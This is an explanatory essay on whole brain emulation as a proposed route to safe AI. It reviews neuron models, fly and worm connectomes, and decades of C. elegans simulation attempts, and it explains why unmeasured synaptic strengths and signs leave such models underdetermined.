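# What simulations of worm and fly nervous systems show about whole brain emulation as a route to safe AI

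## What a brain emulation is and why AI safety researchers study it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into a computer as a running model that reproduces the brain's internal causal activity, and so its behaviour, at a chosen level of detail. An emulation of a human brain would be an emulated person, also called an upload, em or digital person. Nobody has made one, or even a program that reproduces a roundworm's normal range of behaviour, although the laboratory worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (C. elegans) has only 302 neurons and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole brain emulation.

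Some of the interest in brain emulation comes from AI safety researchers, because engineers have no reliable way to give an AI system the values they want it to have, whereas a person already has values. If a computer could run a faithful copy of someone trustworthy, the copy might supervise AI systems or do their work instead. This plan depends on the copy being faithful, and defining "faithful" requires some neuroscience.

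### Neurons, synapses and a simple model neuron

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and passes them on through another fibre called the axon. The signal in the axon is usually a spike, a jump in voltage that lasts about a millisecond. The axon meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a very narrow gap. An arriving spike releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and shifts the voltage of the receiving cell. This shift makes the receiving cell either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Every synapse has a sign (excitatory or inhibitory) and a weight (how strong the effect is). Some neurons also share gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections.

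Most large models of small brains use a drastic simplification of all this, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has one voltage, V, which changes according to

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

Here I(t) is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane, V_rest is the voltage the cell settles to without input, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires a spike and V drops back to a reset value. If τ is 20 milliseconds and an input raises V by 10 millivolts, only about 3.7 of those millivolts remain after 20 milliseconds. Two inputs that are each too weak to cause a spike can therefore cause one together if they arrive in quick succession, but not if they arrive a tenth of a second apart.

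In a network, the current into each cell is a sum over its incoming synapses, and every term in the sum needs a weight and a sign. A wiring diagram shows which synapses to include, but modellers have to measure, guess or fit the rest, including τ and the threshold. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single digital neuron with a few synapses needs at least hundreds of parameters, and often millions in more detailed models.

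### Mapping the wiring and recording the activity

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. Making one requires a dead brain and an electron microscope, because the gap at a fly's synapse is only 10 to 20 nanometres wide, far too small for an ordinary light microscope to show. The largest finished example is the map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of the spinal cord) that Berg, Beckett and colleagues published in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. According to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, published by the British public research funder UKRI, the team cut the tissue, which is about the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces. For a year, seven microscopes repeatedly scanned the surfaces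 of the pieces, and between scans a tool shaved off a layer around one ten-thousandth the width of a hair.

Software then has to follow each neuron through the stack of images. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one method, in which a neural network starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that belong to the same object. The network sometimes merges separate cells or breaks one cell into fragments, so people check the output. The male fly reconstruction took a total of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

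Even a map described as "complete" can account for nearly every neuron but leave most individual synapses without two identified partners. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, presents a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord from 7,010 sections, on which 155 proofreaders worked for about three and a half years. A neural network located the synapses. In a test, 87% of the synapses it marked were real, and it found 78% of the real ones. The team has so far traced both ends to identified cells for only 18% of synapses. This gap may be less serious than it seems, because the relative synapse counts between known cell types agree well with those in other fly maps.

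Electron microscopy images show that a synapse exists and roughly how big it is, but hardly anything about the receptors and ion channels that determine what it does. Software can predict from the images which neurotransmitter a cell releases, which gives a first guess at whether its synapses excite or inhibit other cells.

Researchers need a living animal to learn how neurons behave. In calcium imaging, they alter an animal's genes so that its neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron is active. A microscope films the glow. The method can record up to a million neurons at once in a mouse, but Zanichelli and colleagues give typical rates of 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to catch individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. No experiment has yet recorded any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. The closest are recordings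 of about half the neurons in C. elegans and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish.

Filming neurons shows which ones are active together, but not which ones drive the others. Optogenetic stimulation helps researchers find out. They give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, switch them on with a flash of light, and watch how the others respond.

The table shows how far the mapping has gone. Its figures for the fly larva come from Dattaro's *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement*, and those for the adult female fly brain come from FlyWire, a consortium of scientists and volunteers. The zebrafish entry draws on Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, and the human entry draws partly on Google Research's *Open datasets*.

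| Animal | Neurons | State of the connectome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. elegans | 302 | Complete; about ten reconstructions of whole nervous systems | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fruit fly, larva | 3,016 | Complete; 548,000 synapses | Dattaro |
| Fruit fly, adult female brain | 139,255 | Complete and proofread, October 2024; over 50 million synapses | FlyWire |
| Fruit fly, adult male brain and nerve cord | about 166,700 | Complete and proofread, September 2026; 124 million synaptic connections | UKRI |
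| Fruit fly, adult female brain and nerve cord | about 160,000 | 155,916 neurons proofread or roughly proofread, 2026; 18% of synapses with both partners identified | *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 140,000 | Draft, 2026; proofreading continues | Janelia |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Zanichelli and colleagues |
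| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses | Google Research |

The human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its neurons.

### Emulation and simulation

In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, distinguished simulation from emulation. The field relies on this distinction, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt it. A simulation matches the original system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it need not reproduce the system's internal processes. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

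A large language model trained on a person's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary model fails because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. Many different brains could have written the same pages, and training on those pages cannot determine which one did.

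A model that starts from real wiring can have the same problem. If its builders copy the connections from a connectome and then adjust the unknown weights until the output looks right, many sets of weights may fit equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that passive recordings are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters. A single model can therefore be part emulation, in its copied wiring, and part simulation, in its fitted weights.

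It also depends on the phrase "a chosen level of detail". *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, another Oxford report, describes emulation more ambitiously as one-to-one modelling of the function of the entire brain. Under the definition Zanichelli and colleagues adopt, a model that leaves out hormones, for example, may still count as an emulation at the level of spikes and synapses. Only experiments can show whether that level is enough to preserve the animal's behaviour.

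The distinction gained some public importance in September 2026, when the release of the male fly map led to a wave of online videos in which a "fly brain" played video games or controlled a robot. Mineault (2026) examined the code behind them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

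Zanichelli and colleagues propose a baseline, the "minimal brain emulation", for deciding when a model qualifies as an emulation. They grade models on seven properties, from pure simulation up to the fullest representation. Their report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists requirements for five of the seven.

| Property | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation | Top of the scale |
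|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Approximately all neurons in the brain | Roughly the whole body |
| Connections | Random or artificial | An accurate connectome at the level of synapses | The same |
| Cell types | One | Some diversity | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
| Model of each neuron | None specified | At least a point neuron, such as leaky integrate-and-fire | A neuron with several compartments |
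| Time resolution | None, or very coarse | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | None | No requirement | Connections that grow and disappear |
| Neuromodulation | None | No requirement | Several interacting systems with feedback |

A point neuron is a model neuron that has a single voltage for the whole cell and leaves out the shape of its branches. Plasticity is the way synapses change with activity and experience, and neuromodulation is the slower chemical adjustment of whole circuits, for instance by dopamine. The threshold for "whole brain" is not settled. The report's text defines it as at least 90% of the neurons, while its website defines it as 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

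The baseline requires an accurate connectome, which excludes some very large simulations. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The model does not qualify because the researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution about a million times coarser than the width of a cell.

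But the bar is low for anyone who wants a copy of a person. A model could pass it with synapses that never change, and so be unable to form lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues state that passing makes a model a candidate but is not evidence of accuracy. Schons, who co-wrote the report, sets a stricter standard in the essay, where a viable emulation must also include plasticity, modulatory systems such as hormones, and certain cells other than neurons. No existing model of any animal meets that standard. Schons's list is more relevant to the safety proposal, since an overseer who cannot remember the previous hour would be of little use.

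### The safety idea, and why it starts with small animals

An AI system is usually called aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. Supporters of emulation as a route to alignment argue that a person's values are somewhere in the physical organisation of the brain, so a faithful enough copy would have them too, without anyone having to write them down or train them in. One could choose a person with a record of good judgment, run many copies, perhaps at high speed, and have them check the work of AI systems or replace those systems. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay against pursuing the technology, accepts that an emulated human would be aligned or mostly aligned general AI "in a sense", but warns that such a person would be both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Schons began with a related hope but is now less certain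 of it because AI is developing so fast.

The argument applies only to an emulation, not to a simulation that merely matches a person's outputs. A chatbot trained on everything a trustworthy person ever wrote would cost far less and might give the same answers as that person in familiar situations. But overseeing advanced AI would consist largely of unfamiliar situations, where matching past outputs is very weak evidence that the chatbot would respond as the person would.

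Researchers study worms and flies mainly because they can map brains that they cannot fully record. Mapping uses dead tissue, so microscopes can work through a large brain for as long as the funding lasts. Recording every neuron in a living mammal runs into physical limits, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer from a scan how each neuron and synapse had behaved in life. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a perfect scan and a working model to run it on are each useless without the other. Researchers can learn and check the rules for predicting function from structure only in animals where they can measure both. The larval zebrafish in the table is valuable because the team recorded its brain activity during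 a set of behaviours and then mapped the wiring of the same fish.

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the announcement of the survey, calls faithful emulation of small brains "the necessary first step toward emulating larger ones". Small brains are also cheap enough to map several times, which lets researchers separate the features a species shares from those peculiar to one animal. This distinction matters because an emulation of a person would have to reproduce that person's peculiarities correctly.

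Even small nervous systems are hard to measure. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and that its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that is held still and under a third in one that moves freely. Fly neurons are much finer than mouse neurons and need sharper images. A worm model may therefore fail because measurements are missing, so its failure would not prove that larger brains are out of reach. Success with a fly would also be limited evidence about safe AI, because a fly has no moral judgment for a copy to preserve. But researchers can use a model to predict a fly's behaviour and check the predictions against the living animal, including in situations not used to build the model. Until a method passes that kind of test on a fly, there is little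 reason to rely on it for a person.

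## Forty years of attempts to simulate C. elegans

C. elegans is about a millimetre long and lives for roughly two weeks. It crawls, backs away when poked on the head, and follows gradients of salt and temperature towards conditions it prefers. It switches between roaming quickly and dwelling in one place. If its food runs out, it searches nearby with sharp turns before ranging further. It can learn to avoid a smell that came with harm, and it has states that resemble sleep. A faithful model would have to reproduce all of this, but most attempts have concentrated on crawling.

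### The wiring diagram and the first models

A group at Cambridge under the biologist Sydney Brenner spent 15 years producing the 1986 wiring diagram. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and was not powerful enough for the job, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. The diagram had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions. It combined images of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, so it did not exactly match the wiring of any single worm.

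Biologists found the worm's wiring diagram very useful. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes how Martin Chalfie, then a postdoctoral researcher with Brenner, used it to predict which neurons drive the worm forwards and which drive it backwards. Killing those cells with a laser confirmed the predictions. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, still argued that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Both views are reasonable, because a wiring diagram helps an experimenter choose which cells to kill, but a simulation also needs numbers for how each cell responds to its inputs.

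Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of worm crawling in 1991. *The perfect C. elegans project* (1998), by Hiroaki Kitano, Shugo Hamahashi and Sean Luke, set out a plan for a complete synthetic worm. The three researchers argued that the project was timely because biologists already had the worm's cell lineage and neural circuitry and would soon have its whole genome, but none of these data give the strengths of its synapses. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher who works on worm simulation, reports that neither this project nor a similar one at the University of Oregon really got started.

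Around 2004 a group at Hiroshima University got further with Virtual C. elegans, a model of the worm's motor control circuits. The simulated worm responded to virtual pokes on its head but did little else. The group knew the wiring, but nobody had measured the electrical properties of the cells and their connections, so they used machine learning to find values that made the model respond to a poke as a real worm does. Because the values were chosen to produce this response, the response is not evidence that they match the real worm's. Two members of the group, Michiyo Suzuki and Toshio Tsuji, later co-wrote *Forward and backward locomotion patterns in C. elegans* (2021), which presents another model based on the connectome.

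### Dalrymple's plan to measure the living worm

David Dalrymple, a graduate student at MIT, thought the connectome was the wrong place to start. He explained why in the comments under *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), Jeff Kaufman's LessWrong survey of worm simulation, where he compared a connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but none of the component symbols.

Dalrymple's project, Nemaload, was meant to supply the missing components through experiments. An automated system would use optogenetics to disturb individual neurons in a living worm thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded. After each trial, it would use a statistical model to select the next disturbance. The worm suited this plan because it is transparent and individuals are almost genetically identical. But Dalrymple left the project in 2012, and it ended without a working simulation.

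### OpenWorm

On New Year's Day 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student in San Diego, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had gathered a team for what became OpenWorm. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *OpenWorm* that the project had more than 90 contributors from 16 countries and no central source of funding.

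OpenWorm's software has two main parts, c302 and Sibernetic. c302 generates networks of model neurons and muscles, and Sibernetic represents the worm's body and the surrounding liquid or gel as interacting particles. Activity in the c302 muscles makes the corresponding muscles in Sibernetic contract, which bends the body. In 2018 the body's movements had no effect on the neurons, so the simulated worm could not react to anything it touched.

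Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) explain how the program c302 fills the gaps in the data. A user can choose anything from leaky integrate-and-fire cells to branching cells with ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane, but every neuron has the same cell parameters. The program treats a synapse as inhibitory if the sending cell releases the neurotransmitter GABA, and as excitatory otherwise. By default, it sets the synapse's weight by multiplying a fixed baseline by the number of contacts in the wiring diagram, so a pair of cells with 13 contacts is connected 13 times as strongly as a pair with one.

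To demonstrate forward crawling, Gleeson and colleagues used 39 of the 302 neurons and gave every synapse the same weight. They assumed the signs of the synapses, and wrote that these assumptions needed experimental checking. They also supplied a good deal from outside the network:

- periodic pulses of current into the muscles of the head
- periodic pulses into the first two motor neurons of the chain, in place of a rhythm generator that the worm may or may not have
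- a steady current to keep two command neurons active
- extra excitatory links between neighbouring motor neurons, in place of the worm's sense of its own bending

During five simulated seconds, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm. The simulation helps show how a wave can spread along the body once it has started. Because the modellers supplied the rhythm themselves, it doesn't help answer the harder question of where the rhythm comes from.

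Better cell models required data that did not exist. The standard method for collecting it was patch clamping, in which an experimenter attaches an electrode to a single cell. Sarma and colleagues found that such recordings covered only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so they had to model the rest on similar channels in other animals. They judged the combined model's level of detail "inadequate for biological research". Their next target was tap withdrawal, a reflex in which the worm switches from crawling forwards to backwards. Simulating this reflex would require a closed loop, in which the model's output moves the body and the movement changes the model's next sensory input.

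### BAAIWorm

Zhao and colleagues closed that loop in BAAIWorm, which they published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. They took cell shapes, synapse models and a three-dimensional body from OpenWorm and rebuilt much of the rest.

The model's nervous system has 136 neurons. Each consists of many short compartments, less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, and every compartment has its own voltage. In models of this type the voltage V_i of compartment i changes roughly according to

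C dV_i/dt = −Σ_k g_k(V_i − E_k) + Σ_j (V_j − V_i)/R_ij + I_syn

C is the compartment's capacity to store charge. The first sum runs over the types of ion channel, of which BAAIWorm has 14. Each type has a conductance g_k, which can change with the voltage, and a voltage E_k at which its current stops. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments through the resistance R_ij between them, and I_syn is the current from synapses and gap junctions. In this model, a signal can fade as it travels along a branch, and a synapse's effect depends on where it sits on the cell, unlike in a leaky integrate-and-fire model.

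The equation has many constants, and researchers had measured few of them. Zhao and colleagues checked their single-cell models against patch-clamp recordings from five neurons, which they chose to represent sensory, motor and intermediate types. They derived the constants for the other 131 by grouping neurons according to function.

The wiring diagram determined which cells connect, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusted properties such as weights and delays until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. The comparison used a correlation matrix, a table that gives each pair of neurons a number between −1 and 1 for how closely their activity rises and falls together. The mean squared error between the model's matrix and the worms' was 0.076. The square root of that is about 0.28, so the model's correlations were typically off by about 0.28 on a scale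 two points long.

This is a respectable fit, but correlations do not show which neurons drive which, so other sets of weights might match them equally well. Zhao and colleagues also did not strictly require each synapse to have the sign that its neurotransmitter would suggest, so the optimiser could make a connection inhibitory where the worm's is excitatory if that improved the match.

The model's body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra and 96 muscles in four rows of 24. Calculating the flow of water around a wriggling body takes a lot of computation, so the model applies simplified thrust and drag forces to the body's surface, which lets it run in real time at 30 frames a second. The sensory neurons respond to a gradient of food concentration, the motor neurons drive the muscles, and the body's movement changes the concentration that the sensory neurons detect next.

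The simulated worm makes a lifelike zigzag towards the food. When Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, activity across the network changed and the worm moved forwards less well. So the network contributes to the crawling. But almost any working network would work less well after losses that large, so the experiment cannot show that the worm's particular wiring was needed. To test that, they would have had to shuffle the connections, refit the weights and see whether the model still crawled.

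*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) calls BAAIWorm an impressive simulation but classifies it as a model of "a specific behavioral regime". The paper rejects the label "digital twin", meaning a virtual copy of the worm's complete nervous system, because BAAIWorm's 136 neurons form a restricted circuit for sensing and movement. An announcement from the developers' institution, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, titled *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, describes the network as the entire 302-neuron system. But the model includes only 45% of those neurons, half the 90% required for even a minimal brain emulation. The announcement does acknowledge that the sensory inputs are simplified and that more complex behaviour will need further work. BAAIWorm can find food but does nothing else listed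 at the start of this section.

### What people predicted from the record

Kaufman's 2011 survey found three projects that had tried to combine research on the worm into a complete simulation, and 16 researchers who seemed to have worked on emulating it at all. Groups tried for a while and then moved on. Kaufman had expected to find successes, but he came away thinking that whole brain emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

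Kaufman explained his estimate in the comments. Work on simulating the worm had already taken 25 years, and he allowed ten more. He guessed that simulating a person would take about a hundred times as much discovery and innovation, which gives 3,500 years. Early successes might attract more people and speed up the work tenfold, which reduces the estimate to 350 years. A commenter objected that most of the work in the Human Genome Project had gone into developing methods, after which progress was fast. Kaufman replied that methods for the worm might not carry over to people, since worms are transparent and thin and learn little, but he conceded that this was not strong evidence.

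The factors of 100 and 10 are guesses, and nobody can check the total yet. But researchers had not finished simulating the worm by 2021, so the ten-year estimate was too optimistic, even though it came from the pessimist in the discussion.

Dalrymple expected to finish the worm in two to three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Suprised" [sic] if it was still an open problem in 2020. When another reader asked for precise odds, he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist by 1 January 2020. He split the remaining 0.2% between the worm really being that hard (0.16%) and some event disrupting neuroscience (0.04%). He admitted that the estimate probably reflected the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but he did not change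 it. No such simulation existed by either date. Another commenter, reasoning mainly from how optimistic new PhD students tend to be, had given a 90% chance that there would be no worm emulation by 2015.

A follow-up on the same forum, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2021), found no significant progress from either OpenWorm or Nemaload. It quoted Larson telling CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. The post was too pessimistic about the field as a whole, and its author later said the research behind it was incomplete and added newer work that commenters had pointed out.

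The follow-up also quotes a 2014 post in which Kaufman complained that every worm model had fixed weights and so could not learn. None of the models took its weights from an individual worm, so nobody could claim to have uploaded a particular animal. Kaufman proposed training two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scanning them, and checking whether the simulated worms differed in the same way. BAAIWorm does not attempt this and, like its predecessors, represents a generic worm.

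### Few people, little money and late tools

People who still expect the worm to be simulated successfully reply that hardly anyone has tried. Kaufman could name only 16 researchers, and OpenWorm depended on volunteers. Dalrymple later wrote that with $1 million at the start, he would not have cancelled Nemaload when he did. Larson complained in 2011 that methods for telling whether synapses are excitatory or inhibitory already existed, but that funding agencies had very little interest in applying them to worms.

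The tools for studying worm neurons also came late. Patch clamping can record from only about three neurons at a time. Biologists first put light-sensitive proteins into worm neurons in 2005. The calcium sensors that became standard for filming neural activity, and the microscopes fast enough to use them on a whole worm brain, arrived between 2013 and 2015, after Dalrymple had left. NeuroPAL, a labelling method that gives neurons distinctive colours so that researchers can identify them in a living worm, followed in 2021. The Asterisk essay concludes that the early projects came too soon and that a serious attempt could now succeed.

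The lack of measurement tools explains the failures up to about 2015 well. Kitano and the Hiroshima group could not have measured what they needed with any amount of money. It is a less convincing explanation for the years since, when the tools existed and OpenWorm still made little progress, although someone still had to pay for the experiments. Funding may also have been scarce partly because the problem was hard, since funders had watched earlier attempts stall. And money is not enough on its own. In 2013 the European Union committed about €1 billion to the Human Brain Project, which promised to simulate a human brain and did not meet its goals.

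If neglect explains why forty years of attempts have not produced a working simulation of C. elegans, the failure is weak evidence that whole brain emulation is impossible. It is also no evidence that emulation would be quick with proper funding, since nobody has tried that.

### Worm models in 2026

Researchers have now done something close to Dalrymple's experiment. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light and imaged the responses of the others to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. That year, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in each of roughly 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. In April 2026, MIT News reported that MIT researchers had imaged worms' movements and neural activity together while the worms steered towards smells they like and away from smells they dislike.

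Some modellers use such recordings without trying to reproduce the biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Error fell steadily as the amount of data grew, and extrapolating this trend suggests that predicting roughly two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. The networks are simulations in the strict sense, with no body and no sensory input.

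Other groups still build simulations from the wiring up. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) presents modWorm, whose exchangeable modules connect nearly the whole nervous system to muscles and a body. Its base version involves no parameter fitting. According to a thesis on the project, *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, the model crawls forwards or backwards when the user stimulates the appropriate neurons or pushes on the body. Behaviour that appears without fitting is better evidence for a model's wiring than behaviour its builders tuned it to produce, but here that evidence is limited to crawling.

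OpenWorm continues slowly, and its recent updates include new models of two individual neurons. Fifteen years after the project began, its current goal for the full 302-neuron network is to produce crawling, the simplest thing the animal does. OpenWorm's design document *DD002* requires that the crawling emerge from the model and come within 15% of measurements of real worms.

Computing power does not limit simulations of *C. elegans*. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, ran a 302-neuron c302 model on a single experimental Intel chip designed to imitate networks of spiking neurons. Across three versions of the model, the chip was 514 to 1,211 times faster than the usual software. They judged accuracy by comparing the chip's output with that of the software, but nobody has shown that the model itself is right.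 The comparison relied partly on the timing of spikes, although biologists think only a few of the worm's neurons spike at all.

In *CeDNe*, Moza and Zhang (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to scattered data. Laboratories have separately mapped the worm's wiring, gene activity, chemical signals and neural activity, and Moza and Zhang offer software that links these data sets cell by cell. But nobody has measured the basic electrical constants of most of the worm's cells and synapses, and the software cannot supply them. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically disturbing the living worm to learn how every neuron turns its inputs into outputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, and by 2025 they had not published a budget.

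## Unknown synaptic strengths, signs and cell properties

For forty years, worm models have relied on guessed, borrowed or fitted numbers. The equation for a neuron's voltage shows which numbers the wiring diagram leaves out, and how many.

### The voltage equation

Because few C. elegans neurons spike, modellers often use an equation without the firing threshold of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2018), in *Low-dimensional functionality of complex network dynamics*, write it for neuron i as

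C dV_i/dt = −G_leak (V_i − E_leak) − Σ_j G^gap_ij (V_i − V_j) − Σ_j G^syn_ij s_j (V_i − E_j) + I_i

C is again the capacity to store charge, and each G is a conductance, which measures how easily current flows. The first term is the leak through the membrane, which pulls the voltage towards a resting value, E_leak. The second adds up the currents through gap junctions, which flow from the cell with the higher voltage to the cell with the lower one. The third adds up the currents through chemical synapses. s_j is the fraction of a synapse's channels that are open, which grows as the sending cell's voltage rises, and E_j is the reversal voltage, towards which an open synapse pulls the receiving cell. The synapse excites the receiving cell if E_j is above that cell's voltage and inhibits it if E_j is below. I_i is any current from outside the network, such as current from a sensory stimulus.

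The connectome supplies only which neurons appear in the two sums and how many contacts each pair has. Modellers usually infer signs from neurotransmitters and weights from contact counts, much as c302 does. *Connectomes*, a 2026 article on the uses of wiring diagrams, points out that errors in predicted neurotransmitters carry over into the simulated activity, and that the relation between count and weight is probably nonlinear.

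The table counts the missing values for the whole worm, using the 1986 totals of about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions.

| Quantity | Values needed | What Kunert and colleagues assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance of each synapse and gap junction | 5,600 | 100 picosiemens (pS) per contact |
| Reversal voltage, and so sign, of each synapse | 5,000 | 0 mV if excitatory, −45 mV if inhibitory |
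| Rates at which each neuron's synapses open and close | 604 | 1 and 5 |
| Voltage at which they are half activated, and steepness of the response | 604 | The cell's equilibrium voltage; 0.125 per mV |
| Leak conductance and resting voltage | 604 | 10 pS and −35 mV |
| Capacitance | 302 | 1 picofarad (pF) |

Even this simple model has about 12,700 unknowns in total. The total would be lower if all the contacts between two cells shared a strength and a sign, and more than 4,000 higher if every neuron had 14 kinds of ion channel, as in BAAIWorm. Kunert and colleagues filled in all the unknowns with nine numbers and two rules, one that sets the half-activation voltage and one that assigns signs by neurotransmitter.

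### What a wrong value does to one neuron

Suppose a neuron receives two contacts from one other cell, both half open, and has no gap junctions. Two half-open contacts of 100 pS have a combined conductance of 100 pS. The neuron's voltage stops changing when the leak and the synapses balance, at

V = (G_leak E_leak + G_syn E_syn) / (G_leak + G_syn)

If the contacts excite, this is (10 × −35 + 100 × 0)/110, or about −3 mV. If they inhibit, it is (10 × −35 + 100 × −45)/110, or about −44 mV. The wiring diagram is identical in the two cases. If the contacts excite but have only a tenth of the assumed conductance, the neuron settles at −17.5 mV. (Half open is more than the rates in the table allow, since they cap s_j at one sixth. With both contacts at that cap, the excitatory and inhibitory voltages would be about −8 and −43 mV.)

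The neuron's voltage then determines how strongly it drives other cells. If its own synapses are half activated at −35 mV, they are about 98% activated at −3 mV, 90% at −17.5 mV and 24% at −44 mV. So in this example a tenfold error in strength has little effect on the next cell, but a wrong sign has a large effect.

Strength matters more when inputs compete. With one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, each with 10 pS open, the neuron sits near −27 mV. If the inhibitory synapse is really ten times stronger, the voltage is near −40 mV, and the activation of the neuron's own synapses falls from about 74% to 34%. Conductances also affect timing, because a neuron's voltage settles with a time constant equal to its capacitance divided by its total conductance. This time constant is 100 milliseconds with the leak alone and 9 milliseconds with the two half-open contacts.

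Crude values can still produce worm-like activity. Kunert and colleagues fed a steady current into the model's PLM neurons, which detect touch on a real worm's tail and trigger forward movement. Above a certain input, the network began to oscillate. Two patterns accounted for 99% of the activity of the forward motor neurons, and two patterns of bending also dominate real crawling. Deleting the AVB neurons from the model destroyed this rhythm, and killing them in real worms stops forward movement. The rhythm survived when the AVA neurons were deleted, and real worms can still move forwards without them.

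This is fair evidence that the wiring helps produce the rhythm. The rhythm also persisted when the modellers changed individual connection strengths and cell properties by 20%. But a 20% change is a mild test when nobody has measured most of the strengths and some of the signs may be wrong. The model also had no body, so its rhythm is only a proxy for crawling. Kunert and colleagues accept that their approach excludes any response that depends on finer details.

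### Why fitting does not settle the values

As with BAAIWorm's weights, many different settings may fit the same activity equally well. Suppose cell A has a leak conductance of 10 pS and an excitatory synapse with 10 pS open, while cell B has 20 pS of each. Both settle at −17.5 mV, so their steady voltages alone can't distinguish them. If a second excitatory synapse then opens with 20 pS on each cell, A moves to about −9 mV and B to about −12 mV. A model of cell B that used A's values would therefore predict the wrong response.

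Biologists call this many-to-one relation degeneracy. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) formally defines it as the case where two sets of parameters are far apart yet produce equivalent behaviour, such as the same frequency of oscillation. The paper also notes that neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond very differently to the same disturbance.

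The best-studied example is in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Three types of neuron there repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes the usual model, which has three cells with eight kinds of membrane current each, plus seven inhibitory synapses, for a total of 31 conductances. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reported in 2004 that very different sets of conductance values can produce similar rhythms. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* addresses this by estimating the whole range of settings that fit the data, where ordinary fitting would return a single answer.

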